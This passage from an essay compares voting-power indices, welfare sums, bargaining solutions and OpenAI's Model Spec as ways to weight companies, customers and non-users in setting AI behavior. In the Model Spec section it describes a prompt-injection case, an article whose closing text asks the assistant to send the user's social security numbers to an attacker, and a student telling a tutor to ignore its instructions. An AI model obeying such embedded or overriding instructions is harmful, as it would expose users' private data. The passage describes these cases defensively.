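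However, the index measures only each party's share of the total influence. If every party votes yes or no at random, the three parties other than non-users can vote in eight equally likely ways. Non-users decide the result in one of those eight at every threshold in the table except 81, where they decide it in none. Their index rises to a quarter at 91 because the company's chance of deciding the result falls from five in eight to one in eight. The threshold of 91 also makes the current default much harder to change, which benefits anyone who prefers that default.

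A party's power can change even when its votes and the threshold stay the same. If five votes move from paying users to the company, the votes become 45, 25, 20 and 10, and the company can reach 51 with any one partner. The index becomes 6/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 2/12, so the non-users' power doubles.

Lionel Penrose devised the measure in 1946 and used it to derive a square-root rule for weighting nations' votes. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in the 1960s to challenge weighted voting in local government, and applied it to presidential elections in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968). His best-known example was a county board whose members, as he described the rules, had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and needed 16 to pass a motion. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but one of them couldn't do so even with all three small members, so the small members had no power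 despite holding a sixth of the votes.

Other measures can give somewhat different numbers. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) compares the Banzhaf index with the Shapley-Shubik index. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, the parties join a coalition one at a time, and a party's power is the share of possible orders in which its arrival makes the coalition a winning one. For the four parties here, the two indices agree when a decision needs 51 votes, but when it needs 61, the company has 7/12 of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index and 1/2 by the Banzhaf index.

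A more serious objection is that real voters don't behave like tossed coins. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) criticizes the indices on empirical grounds. If the company and its paying users nearly always want the same thing, their combined 70 votes decide nearly every vote at any threshold up to 70, and governments and non-users have little of the power the index assigns them. The index is still useful for finding rules that leave a party powerless however people vote, as the threshold of 81 does to non-users.

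### Weighted sums of welfare

The hypothetical proposal for a faster default with fewer checks won the vote but failed on a weighted sum of welfare, because non-users had much more to lose. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gave the best-known argument for adding up people's welfare, now called the aggregation theorem.

The theorem assumes that each party ranks the options, and lotteries over them, in line with expected utility theory. This means that each option can be assigned a number, its utility to the party, such that the party ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible results. The party's choices between gambles reveal these numbers. For example, if governments are indifferent between a cautious default and a coin toss between their best and worst defaults, the cautious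 default's utility is halfway between the other two. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the other conditions. The overall ranking, of what is better or worse for everybody taken together, must also follow expected utility theory. And it must respect unanimity: if every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if any party finds it strictly better. Then there are positive numbers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> such that the overall ranking always follows

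V(x) = a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + a<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>(x)

where u<sub>i</sub>(x) is party i's utility from option x.

If two lotteries give every party the same expected utility, unanimity makes them equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on the list of the parties' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each party's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities from the two. The overall value must also be halfway, because it too follows expected utility theory. Only a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, plus a constant, meets this requirement for every such mixture, and the second half of the unanimity condition makes every weight positive.

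The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A ranking can meet all the conditions whether it gives non-users 1 percent of the weight or 97 percent. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which some people's welfare may count for more than others'.

Greaves rejects a different criticism, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities inferred from gambles may not measure welfare. For example, a group that would give up a lot to avoid a small risk of disaster may simply dislike risk. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt that meaning. Even if she is right, each party's utilities only compare that party's own gains and losses, so they can't show whether governments care more about a change than non-users do.

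### Scaling and normalization

Because each scale's unit is arbitrary, a weight in the sum means nothing by itself. Multiplying one party's utilities by k has the same effect as multiplying its weight by k, since w × (k × u) = (k × w) × u. The invented proposal failed with a weighted total of −0.3. If an analyst used a unit ten times as large for non-users, their loss would be 1 instead of 10, and the total would be 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The proposal would then pass, as it would if the analyst kept the old unit and divided the non-users' weight by ten. A company could therefore publish a generous weight for a group and cancel it by choosing a larger unit for that group's utilities.

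The parties therefore need a common scale before they negotiate weights. One method, range normalization, sets each party's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Another, variance normalization, rescales each party's utilities to the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

To compare them, suppose there are ten possible defaults, and paying users and non-users have equal weights. Users care only whether the model answers medical questions directly, so they value the five defaults under which it does at 1 and the other five at 0. Non-users value one default at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. The final choice is between default A, which users value at 1 and non-users at 0.5, and default B, which users value at 0 and non-users at 1.

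Both parties' values already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change them, and A wins by 1.5 to 1. Variance normalization divides each party's values by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 0.5 for users and about 0.22 for non-users. The users' preference for A now counts for 1/0.5 = 2, and the non-users' preference for B counts for 0.5/0.22, or about 2.24, so B wins.

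In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer variance normalization. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they apply the same mathematics to groups of people. They object that range normalization gives too much influence to a party that sorts everything into two categories, as users do here, and too little to one that reserves its extreme values for rare cases.

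They also try to define an "equal say" formally. A party that values every option equally has no influence on the sum, so a party's influence could be measured as its distance from indifference, with each option treated as a dimension of space. If distance means straight-line distance, equal influence requires equal variance. If it means the largest gap along any one dimension, equal influence requires equal range. In a second argument, they require that a tiny increase in weight bring every party the same expected gain by its own valuation, which also leads to variance. They call their conclusion tentative, and the first argument does seem to replace a choice between scales with a choice between kinds of distance, but the second gives variance support that range lacks.

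Under either method, influence depends on the list of options, so whoever drafts the list can shift influence without changing the weights. Adding ten more defaults to the example, half of them direct about medical questions and all of them worth 0.5 to non-users, would lower the non-users' standard deviation to about 0.16, and their preference for B would count for 3.16 instead of 2.24. Under range normalization, middling options have no effect, but adding one terrible default that non-users value at −1 would halve how much all their other preferences count.

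When there are only two options, both methods make every party's preference equally strong unless the party is indifferent. The company's gain of 1 and the non-users' loss of 10 then count the same per unit of weight, so the invented proposal passes by 0.7 to 0.1, just as it would in a weighted vote. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues would avoid this by normalizing over all the decisions a party might face, so that some decisions can matter more to a party than others. They concede that this is much harder in practice, but normalizing each decision separately can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

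Giving parties an equal say is not the same as comparing their welfare accurately. If non-users really have more to lose across the whole range of decisions, normalization hides some of that difference. The paper acknowledges that someone might want this for fairness, to stop a party with extremely strong preferences from dominating everyone else. Parties can also gain by misreporting what they want. In his post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong notes that any normalization that always yields efficient outcomes is vulnerable to lying, unless it lets one party dictate the result.

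### Bargaining and the power to walk away

Bargaining theory starts from what each party gets if no agreement is reached, the disagreement point. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the option with the largest product of gains over that point. The weighted version is weighted Nash welfare applied to these gains, so it chooses the option that maximizes

(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>)<sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × (u<sub>n</sub> − d<sub>n</sub>)<sup>w<sub>n</sub></sup>

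where d<sub>i</sub> is party i's utility at the disagreement point. An option that leaves any party worse off than disagreement is out of the running.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this formula in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that a party with weight 3/5 facing one with weight 2/5 does as well as if three copies of the first bargained as equals with two copies of the second. Cake division can also represent unequal entitlements by copying the parties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that splitting a party into identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the outcome, because the copies' exponents add up to the original weight.

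The formula also avoids the scaling problem. Multiplying party i's utilities by k multiplies the product by k<sup>w<sub>i</sub></sup> for every option, so the best option stays the same. The parties can therefore agree on weights without first deciding whose unit of welfare is larger.

Instead, they have to settle the disagreement point. Suppose two parties are splitting one unit of something, and each one's utility is its share. The formula gives party i

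d<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>i</sub>(1 − d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)

which is whatever it could get without a deal, plus its weight's fraction of what remains. If the weights are equal and neither party gets anything without a deal, each receives 0.5. If the first party could get 0.2 by walking away, there is 0.8 left to divide, so the first party ends up with 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the second with 0.4. Without that outside option, the first party would have needed a weight of 0.6 to do as well. A party with a weight of only 0.1 that could get 0.8 on its own would end up with 0.82.

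An AI company can usually release a model without anyone's agreement, an option non-users don't have. In the invented proposal, if the current default stays in place when talks fail, non-users will refuse to accept a loss of 10, so their 10 percent weight amounts to a veto. If the company instead adopts the new default when talks fail, non-users have already lost 10 at the disagreement point and the company has already gained 1. The company will then reject any compromise that leaves it with a gain of less than 1. Non-users can improve their position only through changes that leave the company no worse off, or by offering it something in return.

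The parties could agree to bargain as if the disagreement point were something else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose an artificial one because they imagine bargaining between one person's moral theories, where nothing in particular happens if talks fail. They consider the worst result each party could get, the result of doing nothing, and a "random dictator" lottery, which picks one party with a probability equal to its weight and lets it decide. An arbitrator could impose any of these on real parties so that the company's initial advantage doesn't affect the result. But the company would have to accept the arbitrator, and it could still walk away.

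Bargaining also protects a party with a small weight more than a weighted sum does. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option gives two parties utilities of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives both 0.7. We assume a disagreement point of 0 for each. Maximizing either the bargaining product or the weighted sum selects the compromise whenever the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. When a good compromise exists, then, the parties may not need to settle their weights very precisely under either method. At a weight of 0.8, the weighted sum selects the first party's favorite and leaves the other party with nothing. The product selects a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the first party's favorite and a 2/3 chance of the compromise, for expected utilities of 0.8 and about 0.47.

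Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or each build their own. Giving each nation's utility a weight in a sum doesn't guarantee that both do better by sharing. A system that serves one nation and ignores the other can still be Pareto optimal, but the ignored nation would build its own. Critch adds that each nation has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone, because a better alternative gets it a larger weight.

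### Weights that shift with the evidence

So far the parties have wanted different things but agreed about the facts. People who disagree about AI behavior often disagree about facts too, such as how often a faster default would cause an accident. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), factual disagreement changes what the parties should want from a shared system.

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

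No robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights will make that bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the color, Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, and they share if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the color to break the tie, but one of the two would still expect no more than 20.

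Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy has to evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the system has since observed:

current weight of party i ∝ w<sub>i</sub> × P<sub>i</sub>(observations so far)

If Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 each and the cake is red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, Alice's weight is 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. When the parties have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation, so their weights stay the same and Harsanyi's fixed sum is efficient.

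Over a longer period, modest disagreements can change weights substantially. Suppose the company and non-users share control of a default, with starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The company puts the chance of a serious incident in any month at 5 percent, and non-users put it at 10 percent. After a year without incidents, the company's weight rises to 0.88. If incidents occur in three of the twelve months, it falls to 0.45, below the non-users' 0.55.

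The parties should accept this rule, since each expects to gain by its own estimates, and they can write it down before anyone knows who will be right. But a party that loses its bet has less reason to keep to the deal. Critch and Russell say that more attractive contracts depend on the parties staying willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. An AI company that had lost most of its weight over a system on its own servers would be well placed to break the deal.

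The expected gains are also partly an illusion, because Alice and Bob can't both be right. Whatever the color, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while an even split is worth 40 in total. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet is worth 15 to each on average, less than the 20 they gave up. Greaves reports a related objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont to the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem. They argue that people may be the final authority on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

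Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, one party often has information that the other lacks. An AI company, for example, has test results that non-users have never seen. Under a rule that shifts weight toward the party with better forecasts, the company would gain weight by keeping those results private, provided they improved its forecasts. Critch suggests that parties might trade some of their weight for information, and warns that they may misreport their beliefs.

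Whether the drift is acceptable also depends on why the parties were given their original weights. Two nations that each paid for half of a system might reasonably bet part of their control on their forecasts. But if non-users have weight because the system can injure them, a bad forecast doesn't reduce the injury, and a rule that cuts their weight after a year without injuries leaves them less protected the next year. Non-users would do better with fixed weights and one shared set of forecasts, though the parties would then have to agree on who makes the forecasts.

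## The case for weighting AI companies and paying customers

Voting, adding up welfare and bargaining all take each party's weight as given, as cake division does. AI companies and their paying customers have the most familiar claim to large weights. OpenAI's published rules already give OpenAI, its business customers and its users nearly all the direct control over how its models behave.

### The case in its own terms

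An AI company has a claim, first, because its engineers build the model and its investors pay for the computing power. If the model then helps somebody make a weapon, regulators and courts will hold the company responsible, so it has good reason to want the last word on what the model does. Suppose a panel has votes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the company holds the 40. Paying users, governments and non-users could together outvote the company 60 to 40 on a default for the model, and the company would still pay the damages if that default caused harm.

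Customers' claim rests on their payments as evidence of what they want. Someone who pays for a faster model gives up money she could have spent on something else, which is stronger evidence that she wants it than saying so in a survey. The amount she pays also indicates how much she wants it, which a vote does not.

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its rules adds an argument from autonomy for having its models follow instructions, within limits, instead of judging for themselves what would benefit society. If OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. Customers can decide more of those questions themselves when they direct the models.

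Competition gives users some influence even over decisions they have no vote on, because a company that ignores its users will lose them to a rival. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

People can hold this view and still think outsiders matter. Pedestrians have no vote in the design of a car, and most people accept this because safety law and the courts protect pedestrians.

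### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook that contains the Chain of Command, puts much of this view into practice. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into six levels, with the highest first:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec | Don't give out private information about people |
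| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | Business customers, and some defaults in the Spec | Give the student hints, not answers |
| User | People using the product, and some defaults in the Spec | Solve this problem for me |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
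| No authority | Web pages, quoted text, files, and the model's own earlier messages | A spam comment that tells the model it isn't spam |

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 Model Spec, pointed out that whoever controlled the top level could change all the other rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company renamed that level root and raised it above system messages. OpenAI employees therefore can't use a system message to cancel a root rule, but the company can still rewrite the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest revision, from October 29, 2026, with its predecessor and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

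The levels form a priority order. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business customer sets up a math tutor to give a ninth-grader hints. If the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. The ranking applies in the same way whether the student is idly curious or has an exam in an hour.

Weights can give a different result from the ranking. Suppose sticking to hints is worth 1 to the business customer and the full answer is worth 10 to the student. If the business customer's weight were 60 and the student's were 40, the student would win by 400 to 60. No pair of positive weights can reproduce the ranking in every case. Even if the business customer's weight were a thousand times the student's, the student would win whenever she had more than a thousand times as much at stake.

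When instructions are unclear, the model should consider what business customers, users, third parties and OpenAI would plausibly want. This can be closer to weighing their interests, although OpenAI doesn't assign them numerical weights.

The ranking also matches payment only loosely. A free user has the same authority as a subscriber, and OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue. If a free user who is short of money asks about upgrading for occasional coding hints, the model should tell her that the free plan may be enough. Subscribers pay for better service, such as access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 to eligible paid plans but not to free accounts. But a firm that pays to build on the model can give it instructions that outrank those of the firm's users, an authority that no ordinary subscription provides.

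OpenAI says it gives business customers so much latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive in an open market. If the math tutor gave too few hints, families would switch to another one, so OpenAI wouldn't have to decide how many it should give.

Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable control over the Spec. According to OpenAI's March 2026 account, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different functions approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and the reviewers include legal, communications and policy staff as well as researchers. This is a large group for a company document, and it may catch mistakes that a small team would miss. But business customers and users have no vote, although Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five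 core values* that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

The phrase "those who build, fund and answer for a system" therefore covers parties with different roles. Employees build the model and approve its rules, investors fund it, and the company as a legal entity is liable for it. An argument that supports a claim for one of them doesn't automatically support the same claim for the others.

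### What non-users get

OpenAI's rules protect non-users mainly by limiting what customers can get from the model. A user can get the Toronto mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. The model should also refuse to print a songwriter's copyrighted lyrics, or to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. These limits are at root level, so on these points a non-user's interests outweigh any customer's wishes, however much the customer pays. The 2026 revision also names "care" as one of five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this includes attending to the circumstances of people the model affects.

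An AI can consider what someone wants without giving them a say over its behavior. Suppose a tenant emails her landlord asking that nobody forward the message, and the landlord's AI assistant reads it. The assistant should treat her request as information about what she wants, not as an instruction.

There is a good security reason for this. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to search her email for social security numbers and send them to an attacker. If outside text had authority, anyone could take over an assistant by putting instructions in something it reads. This danger justifies denying outsiders the power to instruct the model during someone else's conversation, but it doesn't justify excluding them from writing the rules, where the same danger doesn't arise.

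OpenAI can also reduce the consideration given to non-users without asking them. The October 2025 text had a root-level section on side effects that instructed models to favor approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. In the 2026 revision, OpenAI moved the control of side effects to user level, where a user can explicitly override it, but kept the root-level limits on harm. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

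A non-user also can't count on the model to act on her behalf. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting a user on their own initiative. Its staff may refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police, but OpenAI makes that decision too.

### Weighting parties by what they contribute

If the people who make a system valuable should direct it, their weights could match their contributions. But this is difficult because several parties may each be necessary. The model wouldn't exist without the company, and it would have no value to anyone if nobody used it.

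The Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the standard way to divide credit in such cases. As in the Shapley-Shubik index of voting power, the parties join one at a time in random order, but here each gets credit for all the value that its arrival adds:

φ<sub>i</sub> = average over all orders of [v(S<sub>i</sub> plus i) − v(S<sub>i</sub>)]

Here S<sub>i</sub> is the set of parties that arrive before party i, and v(S) is the value that a group S can produce on its own.

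Suppose two users each add 6 units of value, but only if the company is there. The company is equally likely to arrive first, second or third. It adds 0 if it comes first, 6 if one user is already waiting and 12 if both are, for an average of 6. Each user adds 6 if the company has already arrived and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. The company's share is therefore 6 of the 12 units, which gives it half the weight.

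This calculation leaves out the creators of the text the company used to train the model. If the analyst lists them as a second essential party, each user's 6 units require the company, the creators and that user. Each of the three is equally likely to arrive last and complete the set, so each gets 2. Across both users, the company and the creators get 4 each, and each user gets 2. The company's weight falls from a half to a third, although nobody's work has changed.

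The result also depends on how the analyst groups the creators. If they count as two parties, and either party's text would have been enough to train the model, the creators' combined share falls from 4 to 2 and the company's rises to 5. Dividing them into more parties, each with enough text to train the model, shrinks their combined share toward zero. Real training data is somewhere in between, because a company can do without any single novelist but not without all writers at once.

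Whether to list the creators is partly a legal question. They can withhold something essential if the company needs their permission to use their text. If the law lets the company use it without asking, an analyst may treat the text as one of the company's own inputs and return to shares of 6, 3 and 3. The analyst therefore has to decide who owns what before measuring contributions. A non-user who adds nothing to any group's output has a Shapley value of zero, even if the system could injure her badly.

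Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division by Contribution*, apply the Shapley value to problems such as research funding. They calculate each party's claim from the value it can produce instead of taking the weights as given. In their example, a funder has $200,000 for five proposals, each of which can use up to $100,000. The proposals produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of social value per dollar. An equal split gives each proposal $40,000, which wastes money on the least productive. Maximizing total value gives $100,000 to each of the first two, so the third gets nothing although it is almost as productive as the second.

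The Shapley values, in thousands of units, are about 857, 167, 157, 90 and 40. They add up to 1,310, the most that the budget can produce. Giving every proposal enough money to produce its full Shapley value would take about $277,000, which is more than the funder has. The funder can bring every proposal to at most about 72 percent of its Shapley value, with $61,900 for the first proposal and $28,900 for the last. This is a sensible compromise, since the second and third proposals now receive nearly equal amounts and the total value is higher than under an equal split.

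Shapley values here also depend on which proposals are on the list. If the third proposal had never arrived, the budget could still produce 1,310, but the second proposal's Shapley value would rise from 167 to about 227 because it would no longer have a close substitute. A funder can defend its list by pointing to an application deadline, and it can score every proposal for social value on one scale. AI companies have no agreed list of contributors and no agreed scale for scoring them.

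### A share of the profit or control over the model

Even a perfect measure of contribution might justify only a share of the proceeds. Bei and colleagues build on a scheme by the economist Hervé Moulin, who assumed that the parties could pay one another. The group chooses whatever produces the most total value, and the parties then make payments that leave each with its Shapley value. A party's contribution determines what it earns but gives it no extra control over what the group does. In the example of the company and its two users, the scheme would pay the company 6 of the 12 units without letting it choose the model's default.

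Ownership has a similar limit. A firm that pays for a factory can keep its earnings but doesn't gain a right to fill the neighbors' houses with smoke.

Companies can reply that profit and control are hard to separate. Investors put up money because they expect the company to decide how to earn it back. An outside panel that could forbid the model's most popular uses could wipe out the investors' return while risking none of its own money. Companies can also point out that many of their decisions concern only their own service. A company that declines to offer a feature isn't ruling over its users, just as a restaurant isn't ruling over diners when it leaves a dish off the menu.

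The restaurant comparison works as long as users can go elsewhere and the feature affects nobody else. It is weaker for a default that exposes outsiders to risk, since they never chose the service and can't opt out of the risk. Investors' need for a return supports a good deal of control over prices and products, but companies in many industries earn returns under safety rules they didn't write.

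### What payments measure

Payments reflect wealth as well as desire. Suppose one user earns $10,000 a month and would pay $100 of it for a model that drafts emails faster. Another earns $500 and would pay $10 for a model that explains the label on her medicine. Measured in dollars, the faster emails count ten times as much, although the second user would pay twice the share of her income.

A defender of market evidence could answer that governments can redistribute income if it is unfairly distributed, and that payments by people with similar incomes are still informative. An AI company could also give all users the same number of tokens to spend on the features they want. Their spending would show how much each feature matters to each person without giving richer users more influence.

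Giving users equal budgets of tokens instead of relying on dollars is a real improvement, but the budgets then become the weights, as in the AnyPrice share. Someone has to decide that the budgets should be equal, just as someone who relies on dollars decides to use the existing distribution of income as the weights. Tokens for users would still leave out people who never use the product.

### When competition protects people

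OpenAI's trust in an open market depends on users being able to notice a restriction and leave. In another of its examples, a shopper asks a store's chatbot for a competitor's product, and the chatbot offers the store's own products instead. She can see this and open another website. But OpenAI also acknowledges that users may not know about a business customer's instructions, and that the business and its users may have different goals. A shopper can't easily leave because of an instruction she never discovers.

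Some users don't choose the product. A school may pick the math tutor, and an employer the office assistant. The school may well be right to insist that the tutor give hints instead of answers, but the tutor's maker then loses sales for displeasing schools rather than students.

OpenAI makes this argument about rules that are too restrictive, but the argument doesn't extend to rules that are too permissive. If a business customer lets its users do something that harms only outsiders, those users have no reason to leave and may even prefer the product. OpenAI deals with this through its root rules, so protection for non-users depends on the company's judgment and on the law.

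Competition among business customers also can't change the underlying model. If every tutoring app runs on models from the same few AI companies, a family that switches apps may still be subject to the same root rules. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported in August 2026 that Altman himself was worried about a few powerful players controlling AI.

The number of sellers also affects the argument from contribution. In the example with two users, a single company gets 6 of the 12 units. If a second, interchangeable company joins, either one can serve both users, so neither is essential. Each company then gets 2 units, and each user gets 4 instead of 3. With five interchangeable companies, each user gets 5, and the companies share the remaining 2. A company's contribution is therefore largest when it has no rivals, which is also when competition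 restrains it least. The two arguments for company control weaken each other, because evidence that a company is indispensable is also evidence that its customers can't leave.

Defenders may reply that competition authorities can keep markets open, and that even a dominant company has to worry about new rivals. Both replies have some force, but the first relies on governments, so it supports giving governments some of the weight.

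### Liability

A company that has to pay for harm needs the power to prevent it. Otherwise liability would be unfair to the company, and the threat of paying damages couldn't make the model safer. OpenAI accordingly lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of the three goals of its Model Spec. Keeping control in one place also makes it easier to tell who was responsible when something goes wrong.

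The argument from liability supports a veto more than a general right to direct the model. A company that would be liable for bomb-making instructions must be able to make the model refuse to give them. But if non-users ask for an extra check before the model acts on their medical records, liability gives the company no reason to object, although the cost might. The argument fits OpenAI's root rules well because they are mostly prohibitions, but OpenAI's control over every other default needs a different justification.

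If the people who bear the losses from a system's mistakes should control it, then who gets control depends on the law. Where courts hold business customers responsible for their own products, this reasoning would give those customers a veto. Where nobody has to compensate an injured non-user, she bears the loss herself, so the same reasoning would give her some of the control.

The company could answer that making it pay for her injury is a better remedy, because this would leave control where it is and give the company a reason to protect her. That would work for injuries that a court can trace to a particular model and put a price on. It would do little for people whose individual losses are too small to sue over or come from many systems at once.

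## The case for weighting people by what they stand to gain or lose

If an AI system injures a non-user and nobody compensates her, she bears the harm from a decision that other people made. Many democratic theorists think this alone gives her a claim to share in the decision. Their all-affected principle holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. They credit its modern form to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include but was also troubled by it. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much.

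Many non-users could say the same of AI companies. Kasy (2024) points out in *The Political Economy of AI* that employers use predictive systems to assess job applicants, courts use them to set bail and banks use them to approve loans. *Which Humans?* (2025) adds that child-welfare agencies use them to help decide where to place children. In each case an institution chooses the system, and the applicant, defendant or child lives with the result. Other non-users lose work to a cheaper system, or learn that a stranger has used AI to imitate their voice. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human rights group IHRB, describes communities in a growing number of countries organizing against data centers, whose neighbors may never use AI.

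### From being affected to having a stake

The all-affected principle determines who should take part in a decision, but not how much influence each person should have. If a company changes how its model scores job applicants, a recruiter may save a minute per application and an applicant may lose a career. With one vote each, the recruiter's small gain would carry the same weight as the applicant's much larger loss.

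In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. They measure stakes by how well people's lives go, not by money. An AI company has no well-being of its own, so if a safety rule cuts its revenue, the loss counts only to the extent that it makes the lives of its staff, investors and customers worse.

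Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend weighting people by their stakes partly on grounds of respect. Equal votes show equal respect when people have about the same at stake, as citizens roughly do in a national election, but when stakes are very unequal, they let people with little at stake overrule those with a great deal to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue from autonomy that a decision that concerns only one person should be hers alone, and by extension that people should have more power over the decisions that concern them more.

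Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the point about autonomy with three people and three proposals. Each person favors a different proposal, which matters immensely to her, and opposes the other two, which matter only slightly to her. With equal votes, every proposal fails 2 to 1, so each person loses the decision that matters most to her. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three proposals pass, provided that each proposal's supporter has more at stake in it than its two opponents combined.

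### Why stake-weighted votes pick the option with more welfare

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem, which is easiest to follow with two options, x and y. Let u<sub>i</sub>(x) be person i's welfare under x. Her stake is the size of the difference between u<sub>i</sub>(x) and u<sub>i</sub>(y), and she casts that many votes for whichever option is better for her.

Each person who does better under x therefore adds u<sub>i</sub>(x) − u<sub>i</sub>(y) to the votes for x. Each person who does better under y adds u<sub>i</sub>(y) − u<sub>i</sub>(x) to the votes for y. Subtracting the second kind of vote reverses its sign, which turns it into u<sub>i</sub>(x) − u<sub>i</sub>(y) as well. The margin is therefore the same expression summed over everyone:

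votes for x − votes for y = sum over all i of [u<sub>i</sub>(x) − u<sub>i</sub>(y)]

The right-hand side is total welfare under x minus total welfare under y, so x wins exactly when it produces more welfare. People who are indifferent add nothing to either side.

Suppose a change to a model's default would benefit three users by 1 unit each and harm one non-user by 5 units. The change passes 3 to 1 if everyone's vote counts equally, but fails 5 to 3 if votes are weighted by stakes. It would have reduced total welfare by 2 units.

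The proof assumes that different people's welfare can be measured on a common scale, as Harsanyi's weighted sum did, and that people vote for what is better for them. With three or more options, each person's weight must be calculated separately for every pair, because someone may care a lot about the choice between x and y but hardly at all about the choice between y and z. But unlike equal votes, stake-weighted votes can't produce cycles, because they always favor the option with the higher total welfare.

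Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who can judge people's stakes may still need a vote to pick the best option, because they often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, patients clearly have more at stake than administrators in how a diagnostic model works, but only patients can say whether they would accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed tumors.

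In the example, the non-user has five of the eight votes, so she has all the voting power even though her votes are only proportional to her stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this because the theorem requires proportional votes, and they add that the gap between votes and voting power is small in large electorates.

### Extra weight for people who are worse off

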